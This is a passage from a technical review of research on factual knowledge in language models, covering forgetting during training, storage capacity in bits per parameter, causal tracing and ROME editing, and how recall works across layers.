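so every doubling of the elapsed time cost the same fraction. They call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. For the 500-billion-token checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, a was 0.25 for exact sentences after repeated copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Repetition gave larger gains at first, but by the end of the experiment the two methods had reached similar levels. Chang and colleagues take this as a reason to remove duplicates from training data. The evidence for it is weak at the latest checkpoint, where the rate of forgetting for paraphrased test sentences was 0.21 in both cases.

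A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure to a fact than one with a billion, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. More pretraining thus seems to help mainly by presenting facts more often. Chang and colleagues infer that a model will never learn a fact, however long it trains, if the gap between exposures is so long that the gain from one vanishes before the next. They estimated this threshold by extending the fitted lines and didn't test gaps that long. The threshold also depends on the training setup, since cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made it dozens of times shorter in tokens.

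### Facts in Wikipedia

Gottesman and colleagues studied facts that occur naturally in training text, using their LMEnt models, which were trained on Wikipedia with every entity labelled. They tested a billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted a fact as learned if the model correctly answered at least one question about it. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the popularity of either. Making the model larger helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but hardly helped with rarer ones.

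Frequency did not fully determine which facts the model learned, however. It learned 8% of facts that appeared only one to ten times between two tests, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. A model can sometimes guess a person's country or religion from the name, so correct answers about rare facts don't refute the idea of a threshold. For the most frequent facts, the model was more often correct when passages named both entities instead of writing "he" or "the team". These findings are correlational, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing such indirect mentions with names to test whether the wording affects learning.

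The model learned most in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. Smaller updates probably do less damage to facts already stored, which may explain this result. In the OLMo experiment, forgetting after repeated copies was slower at the latest checkpoint, but the difference disappeared when Chang and colleagues trained all checkpoints at the same constant learning rate.

In experiments on both artificial and natural text, a model learns a fact over repeated exposures and forgets it while training on other material. Forgetting is gradual in ordinary pretraining and sudden in fine-tuning on facts about new people. This difference fits the results on replay, because a large mixed corpus keeps repeating old facts. The experiments on natural text didn't test whether hallucination begins at the same time as recall.

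They also don't confirm the plateau. OLMo had probably long passed any plateau by 170 billion tokens, and tests 20,000 steps apart could miss one in the Wikipedia models. The closest evidence for one is that the smaller OLMo model's earliest checkpoint learned the inserted facts much less steadily than later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can acquire facts reliably.

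## How many facts fit in a model

New facts can overwrite old ones, which suggests a limit on how many a model can hold. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured that limit by training transformers on up to 20 million invented biographies and calculating how much information each model had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models could hold about two bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width.

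### From losses to bits

Counting correct answers is a poor measure of stored information, because some facts contain more of it than others. A value drawn evenly from n possibilities carries log₂ n bits. These are the amounts for one person in bioS:

| Item | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
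| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | about 47.6 |

The work city adds no information because the employer determines it, but the name adds about 10.6 bits. The generator can form 160 million names, and a model that has learned which 100,000 of them occur will give each a probability of 1 in 100,000 at the start of a biography. That is 1,600 times the probability from guessing uniformly among all possible names, and log₂ 1,600 is about 10.6. Each person then accounts for about 58.2 bits and the whole dataset for about 5.8 million bits, which would take 2.9 million parameters to store at two bits per parameter.

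A real model may know some facts only partly, so the calculation uses its losses. Let p₁ be the model's total loss on the tokens of a name and p₂ its total loss on the attributes, both in nats and averaged over N people. For a model with P parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^(p₁)) + N log₂(S₀ / e^(p₂))] / P,

where N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. If the model knows every attribute, p₂ is zero and it gets the full 47.6 bits per person. If it knows only how common each value is, p₂ equals ln S₀ and the second term vanishes. A model that has narrowed Anya's birth city down to two equally likely candidates, and knows everything else about her, loses one bit. Words from the sentence templates don't count.

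The formula comes from a lower bound on the information the weights must contain. Weights with B bits in total have at most 2^B possible settings. If the generator can produce more than 2^B different datasets, two of them must lead to the same weights, and one model can't reproduce both perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li extended this argument to models with imperfect recall. The bound applies on average over random datasets, because a programmer could build one fixed dataset into the architecture without using any parameters.

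The general bound has a third term, for learning which values exist, such as the names of the 300 universities. The bioS calculation leaves this term out. To test the full bound, the researchers gave people invented ID strings and varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50, the number of possible values for each part of an ID from 10 to 10,000, and the vocabulary from 20 to 40,000 tokens. The best models still stored at least two bits per parameter.

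### The two-bit limit

The researchers trained GPT-2 models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on bioS biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The best models stored more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models with at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of data learned almost everything. At that ratio, about 3.2 million parameters should be enough for 100,000 people, far fewer than the models in the earlier biography experiments had.

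Each exposure in the main experiment used a new choice and order of sentence templates. When models instead saw the same biography of each person 1,000 times, the limit was slightly lower, so varied wording doesn't use up capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li also repeated their earlier question test to check that models could retrieve the stored facts. Only models right at the limit did noticeably worse, with total accuracy lower by a factor of 1.2.

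When each fact appeared 100 times during training instead of 1,000, the limit was about one bit per parameter. Storing facts that are rare in the training data therefore takes about twice as many parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate that these sources contain 20.5 billion words, so the comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, a figure they didn't measure. It also assumes that every fact, including obscure ones, appears about 1,000 times in training.

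### Rounded weights, experts and missing layers

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer possible values to save memory. Rounding the models' 16-bit weights to 8 bits (int8) after training made almost no difference to how much knowledge they stored, even for models at the limit, so a model can store 2 bits of knowledge in each 8-bit weight. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) reduced the limit to 0.7 bits per parameter, which is less knowledge per byte of memory than with int8. A 4-bit weight could in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, but the researchers suggest that achieving this may require quantising during training.

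They also changed the architecture:

| Architecture | Limit after 1,000 exposures | Limit after 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | about 2 bits | about 1 bit |
| Feed-forward layers a quarter of the size | about the same | about the same |
| No feed-forward layers | about the same | more than 1.5 times lower |
| Llama or Mistral design | about the same | up to 1.3 times lower |
| 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

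Llama and Mistral use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two transformed versions of the hidden state. Replacing these with ordinary feed-forward layers removed most of the difference, so gating seems to slow learning without reducing how many facts the model can eventually store.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. The 32-expert models used 8.8% of their parameters to process each token but could store facts in nearly all of their parameters.

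Attention layers can store facts in a model without feed-forward layers, but that result doesn't show how facts are distributed in a model that has both. Allen-Zhu and Li mention an unpublished test in which removing only the last layer from a model near its storage limit could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They conclude that knowledge is spread across layers in a complex way, but the loss may instead occur because later layers are needed to read out what earlier ones store.

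### Useful facts among junk

Most web text repeats few facts worth learning. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took one-eighth of the training tokens from biographies of a limited group of people and seven-eighths from biographies of 100 million others, who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. They measured only what the models stored about the first group. The baseline is 100 exposures without junk:

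| Other seven-eighths of the data | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | baseline |
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | unchanged |
| 100 million people, with a tag on useful texts | 100 | 2 times lower |
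| 100 million people, with a tag on useful texts | 300 | about the same |

The tag was a special token at the beginning of each useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The model was not given the tag's meaning, so it had to learn during training that the tagged facts recurred.

They didn't investigate how the tag works inside the model, but the earlier findings on overwriting suggest an explanation. Without a tag, useful and junk biographies look alike. A confident guess about a junk person raises the loss, and the resulting updates change weights that also store useful facts. If the useful biographies are tagged, the model can recall specific facts when the tag is present and otherwise predict from how common each value is, so the junk disturbs the stored facts less. This would also explain why the 1,000 repeated people did no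 harm, since the model soon learns their biographies, which then cause few changes to the weights.

The experiment is probably a worst case, because the junk had exactly the same format as the useful text. On the web, an encyclopedia article differs from a product listing in style and vocabulary, so a model may be able to tell them apart without a tag. Adding domain names to natural text could therefore help less.

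### Why another study found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. They trained the models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits, each string carried 704, and there were no patterns to learn. If a trained model gives a string probability p, a compression program could use the model to encode the string in about −log₂ p bits. The number of bits the model has stored about the string is 704 minus this length.

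As the researchers added strings, the total each model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete strings. Across models of different widths and depths, the average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training. Doubling the precision thus increased capacity by less than a tenth, which agrees with the finding that rounding to 8 bits loses almost nothing.

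Morris and colleagues call their estimate slightly larger than the earlier study's two-bit one. The earlier study calculated its figure from the losses and tested quantisation separately, although Morris and colleagues say that it used quantisation to obtain the figure. More importantly, the two studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count everything the model remembers about a string, and the model can use all the preceding tokens, always in the same order, to predict the next one. The earlier study counts only the names and attributes in its biographies, although the model must also learn the English templates and retrieve each attribute whatever the wording.

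For the fixed biographies, recording which of about 50 templates each of the six sentences uses, and which of 720 orders the sentences follow, takes about 43 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count these bits, but a measure like that of Morris and colleagues would. If the models memorised these choices as well as the facts, they could be storing more than three bits per parameter.

The amount of training also differed. The random-string models trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so each string in a dataset of 36,000 would appear more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

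*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same general method with random labels instead of random strings and found a much lower capacity, 0.78 bits per parameter, in 96 training runs. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in all three studies, but the number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the task, the model and the training, so neither 2 nor 3.6 holds for transformers in general.

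A full model trained on real text can also save space by learning patterns that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, the models stored less about each passage and predicted new text better.

### Facts as sums of outer products

These measurements don't explain how a grid of numbers can hold so many facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give a possible construction. Suppose each input x has a vector e_x and each answer y has a vector u_y, all of length one. To store the link from x to y, take the outer product u_y e_xᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the ith number of u_y times the jth number of e_x. The memory is the sum of these matrices over all the facts:

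W = Σ u_(f(x)) e_xᵀ,

where f(x) is the right answer for x. Multiplying W by an input vector gives a mixture of answer vectors, each weighted by the dot product between its own input and the one presented. The prediction is the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with this mixture.

Three facts in two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let the vectors for France, Japan and Peru point in directions 120 degrees apart, and do the same for Paris, Tokyo and Lima. The dot product of a vector with itself is 1, and with either of the others in its group it is −1/2. Presenting France to the memory gives

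Paris − ½ Tokyo − ½ Lima.

The score for Paris is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. The score for Tokyo is −½ − ½ + ¼ = −0.75, and Lima gets the same, so Paris scores highest. The same calculation gives the correct capitals for the other two countries. The matrix therefore stores three facts in four numbers. Input vectors at right angles would allow only two facts, because a plane has room for only two such directions.

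The advantage grows with the number of dimensions d. Two random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles, with a dot product of roughly 1/√d. The right answer scores about 1. A wrong answer gets a small contribution from each of the N stored facts, typically of size 1/d and random in sign, and these add up to about √N/d. With d = 768 and N = 10,000, this noise is about 0.13. The noise stays below the right answer's score as long as N is somewhat smaller than d², the number of entries in the matrix. N must be smaller because there are many wrong answers, and the largest noise among them is several times the typical amount. Nichani and colleagues proved that the capacity is proportional to d² up to logarithmic factors, and that a feed-forward layer with m neurons can store about md associations.

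They then built a one-layer transformer for a simple recall task, in which a subject such as France and a relation such as "capital" appear at random places among irrelevant tokens. The attention heads pick out these two tokens, and either the attention matrices or the feed-forward layer can store the facts. The model answers perfectly if either part has enough parameters for the number of facts. In experiments, capacity grew linearly with the total number of parameters, and attention and feed-forward parameters could substitute for each other. This agrees with the biography models that stored facts without feed-forward layers.

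The theory explains why capacity should be proportional to size, but it doesn't predict a constant such as two bits, because it ignores logarithmic factors. It also assumes random, fixed embeddings, whereas a language model learns them. The capacity proofs show only that suitable weights exist. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses what gradient descent learns from a finite sample, and reports that a trained one-layer transformer reaches the best possible scaling in part of the range it tested. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large models store facts in this way.

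### Estimating the size of closed models

If the number of facts in a model depends on its size, a model's accuracy on obscure facts might reveal its size when the company that made it keeps that secret. Bojie Li tried this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) with 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many are about the founding year of a little-known institution, or a computer scientist's research area and one associated piece of work. He removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

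Bojie Li fitted a line to these results and used it to estimate models' sizes from their accuracy. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When he left out each model of known size in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. Each increase of five percentage points in accuracy doubles the estimated size.

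The method doesn't use the figure of two bits per parameter. A founding year carries about nine bits, and at nine bits each, all 1,311 remaining answers would fit in about 6,000 parameters at that rate. The number of correct answers can indicate a model's size only if the questions are a fair sample of the rare facts it knows and its developers used training data much like that of the models of known size. The second assumption is doubtful because, in the biography experiments, the number of exposures changed capacity by a factor of 2 and the amount of junk data changed it by a factor of 20.

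Some models of known size are far from the line. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. The method also underestimates the size of models that decline to answer, because it treats a refusal as not knowing the fact. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Bojie Li attributes to more refusals. He treats such estimates as lower bounds. Estimates above a trillion parameters are especially uncertain, because only a couple of the models of known size are that large.

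The scoring also affects the results. An outside check by Sturb and LawrenceC found that the original version's scoring differed from its description, and that the estimates for leading models were sensitive to the penalty for wrong answers. The revision dropped the penalty. Bojie Li reports that changing the penalty hardly affects how well the line fits the known models, but shifts individual estimates by a factor of two or three, depending on the company. So a good overall fit is weak support for any single estimate.

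Two of the study's findings bear on the experiments with artificial data. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, as the results for the 32-expert biography models would suggest. Newer models were also hardly more accurate than older ones of the same size, with accuracy rising by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Bojie Li takes this as evidence that factual knowledge can't be compressed, but at the top of that interval, a new model would still match the accuracy of one a year older and nearly twice its size.

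### What remains untested at frontier scale

Nobody has measured bits per parameter directly in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest biography dataset contained about a billion bits, and training one model on 10 million people for 1,000 exposures took 64 graphics processors eight and a half days. A trillion-parameter model would need two trillion bits of data, or the attributes of about 42 billion people, to reach the same limit of two bits per parameter. With roughly 70 tokens per biography and 1,000 exposures to each, training would take about 3,000 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

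Large models may therefore run out of exposures to rare facts long before they run out of space. Whether they do depends on how many facts a given amount of natural text contains and how often those facts are repeated, which the experiments with invented biographies don't measure. Real facts are also less independent than invented ones. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, so a model can store related facts in fewer bits than it would need to store each one separately. It is also unknown whether the 8-bit result holds for much larger models, or whether experts remain as efficient when a layer has hundreds of them instead of 32.

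## Following one fact through the layers of a trained model

The figures for bits per parameter show how much a model can store, but not where in the network a particular fact is or how the model retrieves it. Researchers have mostly studied this in models trained on natural text, using short prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a good model completes with "Seattle". The tokenizer splits the name into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", so a left-to-right model can attend to the whole name only from "le" onwards.

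The best-known experiments used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Later studies have repeated some of these experiments on newer models, with mixed results.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

About two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer layer belong to its feed-forward part. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating this part as a memory. Apart from constant terms, it computes

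FF(x) = Σ f(x · k_i) v_i,

where x is the hidden state, k_i is row i of the first weight matrix, v_i is row i of the second, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Each k_i is a key and each v_i a value. The better the hidden state matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to its output. This is only another way of writing the usual formula, so the researchers had to test whether the keys and values correspond to anything recognisable.

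The researchers used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys per layer, and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key, they found the 25 beginnings of training sentences that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, these were mostly patterns of wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows. The standard was lenient, because a pattern needed to appear in only three of the 25 texts and only one person judged each key.

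To interpret a value, the researchers multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They checked whether the highest-scoring token was the one that followed the text that most activated the value's key. The tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, they matched for up to 3.5% of the values, which is far above the 0.0004% for a random token but leaves most values unexplained.

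A single input also activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual value. The model's recall of the Space Needle's location is therefore unlikely to depend on one neuron. These experiments also do not show that the layers store facts, because a key that responds to text about television may not hold information about any particular show.

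### Corrupting the name and restoring one state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that tests which hidden states matter for recalling a fact. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every hidden state. In a trace of the Space Needle prompt by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
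2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of the name. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.

The recovery in the third step is

P(Seattle, one state restored) − P(Seattle, noise only).

The researcher repeats this step for every token and layer. A large recovery means the restored state carries information the later layers can use to produce the answer, even though the rest of the name is still corrupted.

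Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from them.

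They then restored the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts separately. At the last token of the name, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. In another test, they restored a clean state at this token but kept the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring states from higher layers helped almost as much as before. The middle feed-forward layers must therefore add something that the low-layer states lack and the higher ones already contain.

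Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. Such traces usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, so they can identify a region of the network but not a single layer.

### Rewriting a fact

If a middle feed-forward layer stores the location of the Space Needle, changing that layer's weights should change the location the model gives. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second weight matrix W of one feed-forward layer as an associative memory, like the sums of outer products in the previous section, and adds an association to it.

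The key k is the layer's average internal activation at the last token of "The Space Needle", taken over 50 short random texts that end with the name. The value v is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. An optimisation procedure finds v, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

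Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer now outputs the new value for this name. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions other keys commonly use. Its inverse makes the change smaller along those directions to protect other facts.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they wrote for this purpose. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL found the false answer more probable than the true one. The last gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which it still preferred the true answer:

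| Method | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. The edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

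### Where tracing points and where editing works

That agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether it also holds for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these facts, the trace peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. If an edit has to change the layer where a fact is stored in order to succeed, it should work better at layers where that fact's trace is strong.

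Stronger traces did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, stronger traces went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

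This undermines successful edits as evidence of where a fact is stored, but it doesn't refute causal tracing. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows which hidden states carry the information during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a large enough addition at one layer may override what several others contributed. By this account, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them.

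A model might also store the same fact in several places, and then no single location would be the right one to edit. This is the view in the title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). Tracing did pick out the right token to edit, since ROME works better at the end of the name than elsewhere, but Hase and colleagues note that nobody had tested this for individual facts.

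### Three steps from the name to the answer

Tracing shows where information is, but not how it gets to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed it there in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model. They describe three steps, which for the Space Needle would be:

1. In the early and middle layers, the feed-forward parts add many facts about the Space Needle to the hidden state at "le".
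2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract "Seattle" from the state at "le".

To find out when information moves, they blocked attention from the last position to selected earlier tokens, nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They blocked several layers at once because information could otherwise pass between the same two positions in a neighbouring layer. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

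For the first step, Geva and colleagues multiplied the hidden state at the last token of the name by the output matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off the early feed-forward parts at this token reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

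This measures association more than knowledge. The tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". But it does show that the model gathers information about the subject before it processes the words that specify which fact to retrieve, since "le" comes before those words and can't attend to them.

The evidence for the third step comes from what attention adds at the last position. In GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring token in this addition was the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward parts. When the researchers blocked attention to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent token.

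Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. This goes against the idea that attention only moves facts around, and it fits the finding that biography models without feed-forward layers could still store facts. However, attention never extracted the answer for almost a third of the prompts, so extraction by attention doesn't explain every case.

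### How a name activates its facts

The three steps don't explain how the feed-forward layers get from a name to a set of facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Once the state at "Jordan" also contains information about "Michael", one operation combines the two into a feature for this particular person. A second operation uses that feature to retrieve facts about him, such as that he plays basketball. The names have to be combined first because neither one alone identifies him.

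In 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer factual recall at the level of individual neurons. We might expect this to be difficult because no rule gives the sport a person plays from the letters of their name, whereas a network can save work on arithmetic by learning a rule. If trained models store facts as overlapping sums, like the associative memories in the previous section, the lookup may have no simpler intermediate steps to find.

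### The same picture in the biography models

The first step closely resembles what happened in the biography models trained on varied text, where a person's attributes were readable right after the name. In the models that had seen only one biography per person, the attributes were mostly not readable at that point, although these models could recite the text.

The comparison suggests that the three-step account describes only one way of storing facts. Geva and colleagues selected prompts that give little besides a subject and a relation, and kept only those the model completed correctly. This favours facts the model has linked to the subject's name. Facts it can produce only in the middle of a familiar paragraph would rarely be selected, so the account may not apply to them.

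The experiment with invented capitals provides evidence about the later steps. When the model failed on an unfamiliar form of request, the country's state contained the answer, but the state at the last position did not carry the right request to extract it.

Selecting only correct answers also leaves out names the model hasn't learned. The biography models gave confident wrong answers for such names. A network could avoid these errors if its later layers produced an answer only when a feature marked the name as familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) examines this kind of recognition in language models and its connection with hallucination.

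### Tests on newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the end of the name had the largest effect, as in the original study. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from them, early attention outputs also had a large effect.

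A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean hidden state but kept one part of the network at its corrupted values. They did this in the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | Feed-forward part kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
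| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the feed-forward parts matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a corrupted attention layer. They therefore switched off five neighbouring layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top tokens were related to the subject. Switching off early attention caused a large drop in this count in the two Qwen-based models.

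They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers, but the drop has another possible explanation. Early attention has to bring "Space" and "Need" to the position of "le" before the network can identify the tower. Without that step, the feed-forward layers can't retrieve the right facts even if they store all of them. GPT models also have to assemble names, so this doesn't explain the difference between the families, although differences in how their tokenizers split names might. Results also varied within families. Llama-3.2-3B behaved more like the Qwen models in the last test, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

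Other recent studies support the original account more clearly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models and found the same two places in each. One is at the end of the name, mainly in early-to-middle feed-forward layers, and the other is at the answer position, mainly in upper attention layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that even in a two-layer toy transformer, the first feed-forward layer had a larger effect than the second.

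In a mixture-of-experts model, tracing can also compare the separate networks, called experts, within a layer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and found one expert in layer 44 that repeatedly helped restore the right answer, more than other active experts there.

### When a model has stored two answers

The three steps assume that the model has one answer to extract. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens when it has learned two conflicting answers. They generated biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that gave a different university or employer but agreed on everything else. They further trained four pretrained models on this data, and a second copy of each without the contradictory biographies.

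They then computed a next-token prediction from the hidden state after each layer and measured the prediction's entropy. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards zero in the copy without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the other. Two equally likely answers would give an entropy of 1 if the unit is bits. The other three models showed a similar pattern, so the two answers seem to compete only in the last few layers.

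To test this causally, Pham and colleagues took cases in which the model gave the second answer and tried to switch it to the first. One method copied the output of a whole attention layer from the model without contradictions. Another, called JUICE, found the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the first answer and amplified them by a factor of five. They also trained and tested the models on real-world facts from a dataset called DynamicQA, together with altered versions. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched:

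| Model | Best layer copied, invented people | Best layer copied, real facts | Heads amplified, invented people | Heads amplified, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

JUICE's high figures are less surprising than they look, because it amplifies heads chosen because they already support the desired answer. The figures are lower for real facts, so results from invented facts may not hold for real ones. Pham and colleagues found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers when the facts were real, probably because the real names and places had appeared in many other contexts during pretraining.

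To look for a general mechanism that settles contradictions, they also selected the heads that were important for at least half of the people. Copying the outputs of these heads switched 5% to 52% of the answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of those about real facts. Pham and colleagues therefore think it more likely that separate sets of heads extract each answer, and that the set that responds more strongly to the prompt determines the output. They acknowledge that a better search might find a shared mechanism.

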